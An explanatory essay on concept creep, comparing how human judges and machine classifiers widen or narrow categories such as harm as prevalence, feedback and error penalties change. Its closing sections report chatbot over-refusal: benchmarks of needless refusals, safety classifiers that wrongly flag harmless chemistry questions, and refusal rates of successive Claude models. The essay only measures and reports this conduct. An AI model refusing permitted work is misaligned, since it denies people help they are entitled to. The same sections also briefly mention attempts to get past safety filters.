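In medicine and security, a case usually has a correct answer, even if the person judging it never learns it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a medical labelling app to study decisions about skin lesions. The 803 participants included 337 medical students and 54 doctors, only one of whom was a dermatologist. They judged sets of 80 images, of which either 20 or 50 per cent showed melanoma and the rest harmless moles. They received feedback after every image in some sets and none in others.

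With feedback, people were more reluctant to call a lesion melanoma when melanomas were rarer. Without feedback, the decision criterion c was 0.34 at high prevalence and 0.31 at low prevalence, a tiny change towards a wider category that was not statistically significant.

The effects of feedback lasted into the next set. People remained less willing to diagnose melanoma after feedback on a set with few melanomas, even if they completed the next set more than two hours later, and were more willing after feedback on a set with many. Sets without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Wolfe compares the influence of feedback to education because it did not fade as a temporary adaptation would.

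Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe found much the same with images of white blood cells. Some were blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. They tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, and cut the share of blasts from 50 to 20 per cent after 120 images. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Professionals who began without feedback were already reluctant, perhaps because blasts are rare in their work.

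The order of the conditions also mattered. Novices who had feedback first stayed strict after it stopped, even though the prevalence of blasts had returned to 50 per cent. *The joint effect of feedback order and reward schemes on prevalence-induced perceptual decisions* (2025) also reports that the order of feedback was crucial and that different rewards for correct answers had little effect.

Professional experience did not keep people from missing fake identity cards when fakes were rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) showed 100 pairs of photographs to 78 people, 24 of whom had worked in identity checks for at least a year, and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. One photograph in each pair was on an identity card, and 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the cards were fake. Professionals and non-professionals both accepted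 a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare, and wrongly rejected a larger share of the genuine cards when those were rare. In an earlier set of experiments, *You shall not pass*, feedback made this shift larger.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target among other items. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations on average. This effect was smaller when people received no feedback after each trial, but even then they did not reliably widen the category as people did with dots. The true effects may be smaller than reported, since the largest ones came from small studies, which can be a sign that journals favour striking results.

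Widening therefore seems to depend on fairly specific conditions. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude that it is robust when people receive no feedback, don't know the prevalence, and have no clear standard for what belongs in the category. When one of these conditions is missing, the effect weakens or disappears. In face-matching studies without feedback, where the standard is fairly clear, one research team found widening, another found a small amount, and a third found none.

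Many concepts of harm meet these conditions, which makes them more like "blue" than "melanoma". No authority tells people after each judgement whether an unkind remark was really bullying, and few people know how common bullying is. Others may object that a remark was "just rudeness", but that is only their opinion.

Feedback in ordinary life is also often one-sided. In Wolfe's example, airport security staff learn about a false alarm when they open a suspicious bag but probably never hear about a weapon they missed. But feedback can widen a category instead of narrowing it if people hear mainly about what they missed. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare.

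### From a laboratory session to decades of change

The most direct link to concept creep is an experiment on a concept Haslam studied. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that when clear symptoms of mental illness became less common, participants began to count symptoms they had previously excluded as mental illness. The effects were small. The paper suggests that a shift in public attention could produce the same change without a decline in severe illness, for example if the media wrote less about severe symptoms and more about wellbeing.

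The effect is stronger for some social judgements than for others. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) describes research in which seeing many thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. But results differ between judgements of women's and men's bodies, which a general mechanism for comparing items would not predict. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, which also tests a neural network on the task, notes that some findings suggest the effect depends on social context. For some judgements, people may already have standards that a few hundred images cannot easily change.

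The experiments also cover only one of the two kinds of creep Haslam described. Their items vary along a single scale, such as mild to severe or purple to blue, so they can show vertical creep but not horizontal creep, which has stronger historical evidence.

It is also unclear whether people's experience of harm has changed in the way the experiments require. Serious violence may have become rarer in their own lives, but they still see wars and murders in the news. According to range-frequency theory, these extreme cases should keep the range wide and make everyday unkindness seem milder. The theory predicts concept creep only if people compare an insult at work mainly with other events at work, or if the growing share of mild cases has more effect than the extreme ones.

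Finally, a laboratory session lasts minutes or hours, while concept creep has continued for decades and passed from one generation to the next. In the dot experiments, the category depended on the recent mix of items and narrowed when blue dots became more common. Nobody has shown that a category widened this way stays wide after the session ends. For the change to last, people would probably have to record the wider category somewhere later judges will consult, such as a diagnostic manual, a workplace policy or the labels on a set of examples.

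## What do trained models do when a category becomes rare?

When harmful messages become rare, a trained model's category may stay the same, narrow or widen, depending on whether anyone retrains the model and whether the system compares each message with others. If developers retrain the model on the new mix of messages, a simple formula gives the boundary that makes the fewest errors.

### The boundary that makes the fewest errors

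Suppose a bullying filter measures the severity of each message as a single number x. Severity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 among harmless messages and 2 among harmful ones. Both curves have a variance of 1, so they overlap. A message with a severity of 1.5 may be harmful or harmless, because the text leaves out facts that matter, such as whether the sender and recipient are friends.

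The filter makes the fewest errors if it flags a message whenever harm is more likely than not. Let π be the prevalence of harmful messages. For these two curves, the logarithm of the odds that a message is harmful is

log odds = 2x − 2 + ln[π / (1 − π)]

The first part, 2x − 2, depends on the message, and the last part depends only on how common harmful messages are. The log odds are above 0 when

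x > 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π) / π]

At equal prevalence, the logarithm is 0 and the boundary is 1. If harmful messages fall to 6 per cent, as the blue dots did in Levari's experiments, the logarithm is ln(0.94 / 0.06), or about 2.75, and the boundary rises to about 2.38. The model's category narrows, whereas people without feedback usually widened theirs.

Gradient descent leads to the same boundary, because it pulls a message's score towards the share of similar messages that are harmful. For a message of severity 1.5, that share is 73 per cent at equal prevalence and 15 per cent at the lower prevalence. A model retrained on the new mix will therefore stop flagging the message, even though the annotators' standard has not changed.

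Out of 1,000 messages at 6 per cent prevalence, the old boundary would miss about 10 of the 60 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 149 harmless ones. The new boundary misses 39 and wrongly flags 8. Total errors fall from 159 to 47, but the filter now lets through almost two thirds of the harmful messages. People also move in this direction when they receive feedback.

The boundary moves only because harmful and harmless messages overlap in severity. If annotators called every message above a severity of 1 harmful and every other message harmless, the best boundary would be 1 at any prevalence. Developers can prevent the shift by restoring equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples before they retrain.

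### Why a frozen model can look oversensitive

If nobody retrains the filter or changes its threshold, the boundary stays at 1, but moderators who check the flagged messages will find more false alarms among them. The share rises from 16 per cent at equal prevalence to 75 per cent at 6 per cent prevalence.

Moderators who suspect that the filter has begun to count milder messages as harmful can check by running old borderline messages through it again. If the verdicts are the same, the category hasn't changed and the extra false alarms come from the new mix of messages.

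### A small network with a memory

A network that remembers recent items could in principle judge each new item relative to them. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Rebecca Albrecht and Mikhail Spektor tested whether such a network would widen a rare category as people do. They used a long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some information forward. Theirs had one memory unit and read sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1.

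Each number received a label of 1 with a probability that rose steeply around the midpoint:

P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

A number of 0.4 therefore had a 12 per cent chance of the label 1, and a number of 0.6 had an 88 per cent chance. Albrecht and Spektor trained the network in four environments of 1,000 items each:

- a balanced one, with numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1;
- an imbalanced one, with 90 per cent of the numbers below 0.5;
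- one that imitated the experiments on people, with 500 balanced items followed by 500 imbalanced ones;
- one that switched between balanced and imbalanced every 250 items.

Albrecht and Spektor then tested the network without feedback. The choice of training environment made no qualitative difference, so they focused on the version that imitated the human experiments. That version did equally well on both categories in a balanced test, but in an imbalanced test its recall (the share of a category's members that it identified) was 0.61 for the rare category and 1.00 for the common one. They interpret this as the reverse of the human effect and attribute it to training that minimises errors.

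However, a boundary that never moved would give almost the same scores. In the imbalanced test, most of the numbers are below 0.5, and about 7 per cent of those get the rare label by chance. These mislabelled numbers make up around 40 per cent of the items with the rare label. A network that always put its boundary at 0.5 would therefore identify only about 60 per cent of the rare category and 99 per cent of the common one.

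This calculation assumes that the test used the randomly assigned labels. According to the paper, the true category depends on whether a number is at least 0.5, but that rule would make only about 100 of the 999 test items rare. The results table lists 161, close to the 155 or so expected from random assignment.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the boundary moved. The chance of each label depends only on the number, so a boundary of 0.5 makes the fewest errors at any prevalence. In the example with two bell curves, by contrast, prevalence affects the share of harmful messages at each severity.

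The experiment shows that the network failed to widen the rare category but leaves unclear whether the network narrowed it. A better test would give the network the same borderline numbers after balanced and imbalanced sequences and compare its answers.

Even the network's failure to widen its category is weak evidence about other systems. The network was tiny, although Albrecht and Spektor report similar results with other sizes and sequence lengths. Its weights were frozen during the test, so only its memory of the last few items could have changed its answers. Training also gave it little reason to use that memory, because no item's label depended on the earlier ones. Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex architectures might behave differently.

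### Recalculating averages on incoming data

Some classifiers do judge each item relative to others. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network:

normalised signal = γ × (h − μ) / σ + β

Here h is the original signal, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers the network learned in training. Usually μ and σ come from the training data and stay fixed. In test-time normalisation, the system recalculates them from each batch of incoming images. This is useful if, for example, a hospital's new scanner makes every image darker, because subtracting the new mean removes the darkening.

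But the average also changes when a category becomes rare. In the bullying filter example, the average severity of all messages is 1 when half are harmful and 0.12 when 6 per cent are. Suppose the filter subtracts the average severity of incoming messages from each message's severity and flags any message with a result above 0. Its boundary then falls from 1 to 0.12, and it flags about 48 per cent of all messages although only 6 per cent are harmful.

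This filter's category widens, as it does in people. Subtracting the average is the same operation as the contrast term, with a weight of 1, in the simplified model of judging dots. The filter has no opposing tendency to repeat its recent answers, so nothing weakens the effect.

Research on image classifiers has found the same pattern. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) proves it for a simple four-category classifier that subtracts the mean of its test data. When one category becomes more common than the others, its members are more likely to be misclassified into a rarer category than members of a rarer category are to be misclassified into it. Most of the common category's misclassified members are assigned to the categories closest to it.

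They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from ten categories and tested it on unequal numbers. Recalculating the statistics hurt accuracy mostly in the common categories, and the classifier often confused similar things, such as aeroplanes with ships or cats with dogs. When the most common category had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest, the classifier with recalculated statistics did worse than one that kept its original statistics.

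Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the most extreme case, batches of pictures from only one category. The original classifier classified about 95 per cent of them correctly. Recalculating the statistics reduced its accuracy by 75 percentage points, even though the pictures had not changed. Categories that were rare or absent in the batch lost much less accuracy, and some improved slightly.

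Their explanation is that the last layers of a well-trained network represent each category as a tight cluster, and the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If one category fills the batch, the batch average is close to the centre of that category's cluster. Subtracting the average removes the signal that identifies the category, so many of its members fall below the threshold. The other clusters hardly move relative to their thresholds.

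The mix of categories within a batch matters, not their overall prevalence. *TTN* (2023), another paper on this kind of adaptation, describes a test in which pictures were sorted by category, so that most batches contained only one. It reports higher error rates with larger batches and attributes them to more skewed statistics. A moderation system that used this method could therefore change what it classifies as harmful from one hour to the next if harmful posts arrived in bursts.

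Developers can reduce the problem. Vianna and colleagues kept the training statistics for the signals most sensitive to category, which cut the accuracy loss on single-category batches from 75 percentage points to 8. Jang and Chung added a module and trained it on batches with many different category mixes, so that it learned to detect a skewed mix and correct the predictions. The module raised accuracy by 18 points at the greatest imbalance.

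These experiments mostly measured accuracy on pictures with ten possible categories, not judgements of borderline cases. Vianna and colleagues ran the test closest to a harm filter, in which a classifier sorted liver ultrasound images into only two categories, patients with fatty liver disease and patients without it. When the proportion of patients with the disease changed, recalculating the statistics again worsened the classifier's performance.

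The same test included a method called LAME, which adjusts the classifier's outputs instead of its internal statistics. It labelled nearly every image as diseased, whether all the patients had the disease or none did. Vianna and colleagues suggest that it may have been biased towards the training data, in which 84 per cent of the images showed fatty livers. A system can therefore overdiagnose a rare condition because its outputs still reflect the old prevalence, without comparing cases as people do.

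Most language models do not have the problem with batches, because they normalise the signals for each piece of text separately. One user's message therefore does not affect the statistics for another's.

### Flagging a fixed share of messages

A company can produce the same widening with an ordinary frozen model if it sets the threshold by quota. Suppose the filter always flags the most severe half of all messages. When half of all messages are harmful, the boundary is 1, and 421 of every 500 flagged messages are harmful. When 6 per cent are harmful, the boundary falls to about 0.08, and only about 58 of every 500 flagged messages are harmful.

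Half is an unrealistically large share, but a small quota has a similar effect. Suppose moderators have time to check 50 messages in every 1,000. When the harmful share of all messages falls from 6 to 1 per cent, the boundary moves from about 2.02 to about 1.70, and the harmful share of the messages they check falls from 59 to 12 per cent.

Under a quota, only a message's rank matters, which corresponds to range-frequency theory with no weight on range. In people, making the worst messages even worse can counteract the widening, but under a quota it would not, because the messages' ranks would stay the same.

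This is the clearest case in which the organisation is the cause. The model gives every message the same score as before, and only the company's rule makes the threshold depend on the other messages. The rule also hides any improvement, since the number of flagged messages stays the same however much bullying declines.

Whether the quota widens the category of harm depends on what happens to flagged messages. If they only go to a person for review, checking milder messages may be a sensible use of spare time. If the system deletes every flagged message or reports it as bullying, milder messages now count as harmful.

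### Many judgements in one conversation

To save money, operators sometimes give a language model many items in one conversation instead of starting a new one for each. The model then has the earlier items and verdicts in its context.

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how the relevance of earlier search results affects ratings of later ones. Four models scored passages for relevance to a query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight passages that were either irrelevant (0) or highly relevant (3), followed by passages with a true relevance of 2.

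GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored later passages lower after highly relevant ones. Chen and colleagues call this contrast effect threshold priming, and earlier research had found it in people who assess search results.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 showed the effect only in the shortest batches. The difference was not significant with four earlier and eight later passages. With eight of each, the effect reversed, but the reversal was barely significant. The model also had to score the earlier passages, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the passages from that of the model's own scores.

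*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examined yes-or-no judgements on a larger scale, with 12 models and about 84,000 calls. The models judged whether a forum comment was appropriate, code was ready for use, or a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items, a third of them borderline, appeared both in a new conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers. Those answers were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes" or evenly split.

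The abstract states that history moved the models towards "no" by about five percentage points, and the paper mostly describes the models as conforming to their earlier answers. That would be assimilation. But its definition of the bias score implies something else:

bias score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a new conversation)

The target answer is "no" after a mostly negative or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly positive one. The average score after mostly negative answers was −0.113, so "no" became about 11 percentage points less likely. The table converts the scores into changes in the chance of "yes". The figures for borderline items come from the coefficients of Temkit's regression.

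| Earlier answers | Change for all items | Change for borderline items |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11 points | +21 points |
| Evenly split | +10 points | +16 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5 points | +4 points |

The headline figure of five points is the average of three scores with different target answers, so it does not measure a change in the chance of a "no" answer.

Other results in the paper support the conversion. Temkit measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer with "yes" and found that both mostly positive and mostly negative histories raised it, as they did for a small Llama model. GPT-4.1 Nano also called the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate in all ten new conversations, but appropriate in all ten that followed mostly negative answers.

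Any history of judgements therefore made "yes" more likely, but a mostly negative history raised the likelihood more than a mostly positive one. This difference is a contrast effect of about 6 points for all items and 17 points for borderline ones.

Temkit also reports assimilation when the history agreed with an item's correct answer and contrast when it disagreed. A general shift towards "yes" could explain both, because good items would get more "yes" answers after a mostly positive history, which looks like assimilation, and also after a mostly negative one, which looks like contrast. Answers to clearly bad items hardly changed.

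For moderation, "yes" meant that a comment was appropriate. If the pooled results apply to moderation, a model would be most lenient towards a borderline comment after many harmful ones. It would become stricter as harmful comments became rarer in the conversation, which is the direction of change Levari found in people, but it would still be more lenient than in a new conversation. The evidence for moderation alone is weaker, because the overall effect was small and one of its confidence intervals included zero.

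The shift was about the same size after 5 earlier questions as after 50, so a longer conversation should not keep moving the boundary. Temkit also placed five mostly negative answers at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50, and found no difference. A fully balanced history had already produced a shift of about the same size in the same two models, so this result does not show that five such answers are enough to shift a model.

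The earlier answers in these histories were correct, so a history with many negative answers also contained many bad items, and the models may have been reacting to the answers or to the items. About 7 per cent of responses could not be read as "yes" or "no", and the overall effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

### When context pulls the other way

Comparison seems to affect how models use a rating scale even when there is no category to widen. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. They modeled the strength of feeling as proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. When ρ is 1, a sum ten times as large gets a rating ten times as strong.

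For the two models tested in every condition, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 when each sum came in a separate prompt. At 0.2, winning £1 gets 63 per cent of the rating for winning £10. When the models rated all the sums together, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so £1 got only about 10 to 13 per cent of the rating for £10. When the prompt included the model's own previous ratings, ρ fell between these two ranges.

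If ratings of harm changed in a similar way, a mild insult would seem less serious beside severe abuse than on its own. But Marks and Vollberg did not vary how common large and small sums were, so their experiment shows sensitivity to comparison, not a response to rarity.

Context can also have the opposite effect. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a practical necessity. When earlier purchases in the prompt came with such cues, the models' choices on a later question without cues shifted in the direction the earlier cues suggested. This resembles assimilation, and context had the most influence when it was unclear which kind of purchase the model was dealing with.

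Temkit also cites research in which models favoured the most common label among the examples in their prompt. If most of the examples in a harm filter's prompt are labelled harmless, the model could therefore be less likely to flag a borderline message.

These differences may arise because earlier items can serve as a standard of comparison or as evidence about the situation. A death threat may make the next insult look mild by comparison (contrast), but it may also be a sign that the conversation is hostile and the insult is meant seriously (assimilation). None of these studies tested this by making harmful messages gradually rarer, as Levari did with dots and research proposals.

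### Which designs reproduce the human effect?

The table compares the designs when harmful messages fall from 50 to 6 per cent. The boundaries come from the example with two bell curves, and each boundary starts at 1.

| Design | New boundary | Effect on the harmful category |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a fixed threshold, judging each message separately | 1 | None |
| Model retrained on the new mix to minimise errors | 2.38 | Narrows |
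| Model that subtracts the average of incoming messages | 0.12 | Widens |
| Model with a quota of half of all messages | 0.08 | Widens |
| Language model judging many messages in one conversation | Not known | Often widens relative to a conversation with more harmful messages, but can narrow |

The designs that reliably widen the category do so because they define harm relative to other messages, which requires no compassion, politics or other motive. The widening also reverses if harmful messages become common again, because the average and the quota both return the boundary to 1. In a language model, the operator can remove the influence of earlier messages by having the model judge each message in a new conversation, as Temkit recommends for important decisions.

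## Do unequal penalties for missed threats and false alarms widen a category?

A moderator who misses a death threat may face an inquiry, while one who deletes a harmless joke usually gets no more than an angry email. Unequal penalties like these can lower a filter's threshold for flagging once, after which it stays where it is, or lower it again after every reported mistake, so that the filter flags more and more. Only repeated lowering is a ratchet, a process in which successive corrections all move a boundary in the same direction.

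### A lower threshold, set once

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold for a classifier whose errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful message unflagged, and C_FA the cost of flagging a harmless one. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

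p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

With equal penalties, the threshold for flagging a message is a threat probability of 0.5. If the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the filter should flag some messages that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

In the earlier example with two bell curves and equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the threshold drops from a severity of 1 to about −0.10. Out of 1,000 messages, misses fall from 79 to 9 and false alarms rise from 79 to 270. The filter makes more errors overall, but if the penalty is 1 for each false alarm and 9 for each miss, the total penalty falls from 793 to 350.

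Unequal penalties therefore widen a category, but only once. A company that recalculates the threshold every month with the same penalties will get 0.1 each time. Elkan also shows that multiplying all the penalties by the same number leaves every decision unchanged, so a company that became twice as worried about both misses and false alarms would not move its boundary. The growing sensitivity to harm that Haslam describes would widen a filter's category only if it made misses seem worse relative to false alarms.

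Developers can also build unequal penalties into training. Elkan proves that giving each harmless example a ninth of its usual weight has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. If 20 per cent of annotators call a message bullying, this weighting raises the model's score for it from 0.2 to about 0.69. Retraining with the same labels and weights gives 0.69 again.

Elkan recommends leaving the training data as they are and changing the threshold. His reasons concern older methods such as decision trees, but for a harm filter the advice has another advantage, which is that anyone can see how cautious the filter is by looking at the threshold, whereas the finished model doesn't show how its training examples were weighted.

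### A threshold that moves after every complaint

Many companies never estimate these costs and instead adjust a filter when people complain. A simple rule would be to lower the boundary by a fixed step after each reported miss and raise it by the same step after each reported false alarm. On average, each message then changes the boundary by

step × (r_FA × F − r_miss × M)

Here F is the share of all messages that are false alarms, M is the share that are misses, and r_FA and r_miss are the proportions of these errors that people report. The boundary settles where the two terms are equal:

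F / M = r_miss / r_FA

If people report misses and false alarms at the same rate, the boundary settles where the two errors are equally common. In the bell-curve example, that is at a severity of 1, so the boundary doesn't move. If people report false alarms at a tenth of the rate of misses, the boundary settles where false alarms are ten times as common, at a severity of about 0.25. The filter then misses 20 of every 1,000 messages and wrongly flags 200, and people keep complaining, but the resulting corrections cancel out.

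The process settles because widening the category makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. Eventually there will be enough false alarms that even people who seldom complain about them will do so.

If nobody reports false alarms, there is no such balance. Every correction lowers the boundary, which makes this a true ratchet. The widening slows only because misses become rarer, and it would stop only when there were none left to report. With a step of 0.01 and every miss reported, the boundary would take about 3,600 messages to fall from 1 to 0 and about 46,000 more to reach −1, where the filter flags 84 per cent of harmless messages.

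Going from hearing about no false alarms to hearing about a tenth of them therefore matters much more than going from a tenth to all of them. An appeals button that few people use can stop a filter from ratcheting wider, although the filter may still end up far too broad.

The size of the response matters as much as the number of reports. A company that moves the boundary ten times as far after each miss ends up with the same boundary as one that hears about misses ten times as often. If users gradually give up on appeals, false alarms become less likely to reach the company, and the boundary drifts lower each year. This drift would stop when the reporting rates stopped changing, although from outside it would look like a ratchet.

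### What a company can see after a flag

In practice, an organisation often cannot observe both kinds of error, and what it does with flagged items determines which kind it sees.

When a flag leads to an investigation, investigators discover false alarms but not misses. Computer scientists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the original version, in which a learner in a packaging plant looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. The learner finds out whether an apple is good or rotten only by tasting it. Similarly, in fraud detection, a bank that investigates a suspicious payment learns whether it was legitimate, but gets no immediate information about the payments it lets through.

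If the bank adjusted its boundary with the rule above, r_miss would be 0 and every correction would narrow the category. In the bell-curve example, a filter adjusted this way would miss 84 per cent of harmful messages once its boundary reached 3. One-sided feedback can therefore keep widening a category or keep narrowing it.

Learning from such feedback is harder but often still possible. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied how many mistakes the best possible learner should expect in the worst case, assuming one of the rules it considers fits all the labels. If the learner sees every label, the number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of items, T. With apple tasting, a third possibility is that mistakes grow in proportion to √T, which is only 100 when T is 10,000.

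To learn this way, the learner has to taste some apples that it expects to be bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an older algorithm that does so with probability

√((m + 1) / t)

Here t is the number of apples the learner has tasted, and m is the number of mistakes it has made. After 3 mistakes in 400 tastings, the algorithm would taste 10 per cent of the apples it expected to be bad. After 3 mistakes in 40,000 tastings, it would taste 1 per cent. A moderation team can do something similar by reading a random sample of the messages its filter did not flag.

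When a flag prevents an outcome, the only visible mistakes are misses. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of algorithms that predict whether a defendant will misbehave if released before trial. People can see when a released defendant fails to appear in court, but they can't see whether a detained defendant would have appeared. A court that corrected its algorithm using only the visible mistakes would classify more and more defendants as too risky to release.

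| What happens after a flag | Errors that come to light | Effect of correcting only those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigate the item | False alarms | The category narrows |
| The decision prevents the outcome | Misses | The category widens |
| The system deletes the item, but authors can appeal and other users can report misses | Some of both | The category settles where reports balance |

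Researchers call the underlying problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Medicine has a similar problem, verification bias, in which only the patients doctors send for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) discusses child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only for the calls staff decide to pursue.

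Differences between screeners can fill part of the gap, since a strict screener will pursue some calls that a lenient one would dismiss. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some cases are so easy to dismiss that they never enter the labelled data. If all the screeners wrongly dismiss the same kind of call, comparing their decisions will not reveal the mistake.

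Whether missing labels move a category's boundary depends on how developers treat them. Suppose 60 per cent of a group of similar messages are harmful, and moderators check a random 30 per cent of the group. If the developers leave out the unchecked messages, a retrained model will still give the group a score of about 0.6. If they label the unchecked messages harmless, only 18 per cent of the group will be labelled harmful and the score will fall to 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter will stop flagging these messages. If moderators check only flagged messages from then on, the whole group will be labelled harmless in the next round. The category will have narrowed because the developers counted unchecked messages as harmless.

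### Sending patrols where crime was found before

Selective checking can also make a system concentrate on one place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In its simplest model, one police officer covers two areas, and an urn contains red balls for the first area and black balls for the second. Each day, the officer draws a ball, visits the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

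When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to each is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. The system never detects that the crime rates are equal. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes almost only to the second area, because a visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball and the extra balls lead to more visits. The first area produces less and less data.

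Residents' reports weaken this loop because they arrive whether or not the officer is there. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the first should get a third of the patrols, to match its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues' formula for the long-run share of patrols gives it about 27 per cent if residents' reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, and about 9 per cent if the reports have only a tenth of the total weight. Ensign and colleagues also show that correcting the data before they enter the system can remove the distortion.

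The result is mathematical, and the earlier study it builds on simulated drug crime in Oakland instead of following actual patrols. The definition of a crime also stays the same throughout, so the loop changes only where the officer looks.

Uneven monitoring could affect a harm category if a model treated where a post appeared as evidence of harm. For example, moderators might find most harassment in one forum because they spend most of their time there. A model trained on their records could then flag mild posts from that forum and allow worse ones from other forums, so its harassment category would widen in the first forum and narrow in the others.

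### Needless refusals by chatbots

Chatbots provide the best public evidence on whether safety pressure keeps widening a category, because researchers have measured how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. An early test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models from eight families.

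Researchers still use both tests, although *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest's prompts may be getting too easy for the best models. A single test result measures how broad a model's category of harm is at one time, not whether it is widening. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process has too broad a category, but the category may have been that broad from the start.

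Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can be compared over time. The company trains these filters on artificial examples generated from written rules to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats that increase as the old system's refusal rate and compares it with the rates of several newer versions.

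| System | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|
| First version, as originally reported | 0.38% |
| Similar design, rebuilt for the new study | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, with a second classifier for suspicious cases | 0.036% |
| Final version | 0.050% |

The size of the fall from 0.38 to 0.050 per cent is uncertain because the first figure represents only 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The rebuilt system is a better baseline, and refusals fell by about a third from its rate. The rates also include queries that the filters correctly refused.

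The newer systems refused less often, but deliberate attempts to get past the filters also succeeded less often, so the classifiers became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fewer refusals therefore need not mean a narrower category. Cunningham and colleagues set most of the thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. This is one way to prevent a ratchet, because developers who want to block more attacks have to improve the classifier instead of lowering the threshold.

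A classifier can have a low average error rate and still wrongly flag many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A research chemist might notice these errors every day, though most users never would. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions from a general chemistry test but 26 per cent of those from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while blocking the same share of attacks.

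### Refusal rates in successive models

Anthropic also reports how its Claude models themselves respond to harmful and harmless requests. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Opus 4.1 with Opus 4. Figures for later models come from *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's system card, and from Anthropic's own reports on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5.

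| Model and year | Harmless or permitted requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (2025) | Refused 0.08%, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4 | Handled 98.76% safely, up from 97.27% |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Refused 0.23%, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 | Handled 99.78% safely |
| Sonnet 5 (2026) | Refused more permitted cybersecurity requests than Sonnet 4.6 | Refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably |
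| Opus 5 (2026) | Among the lowest refusal rates of any recent model | Similar to Opus 4.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7% | Refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% |

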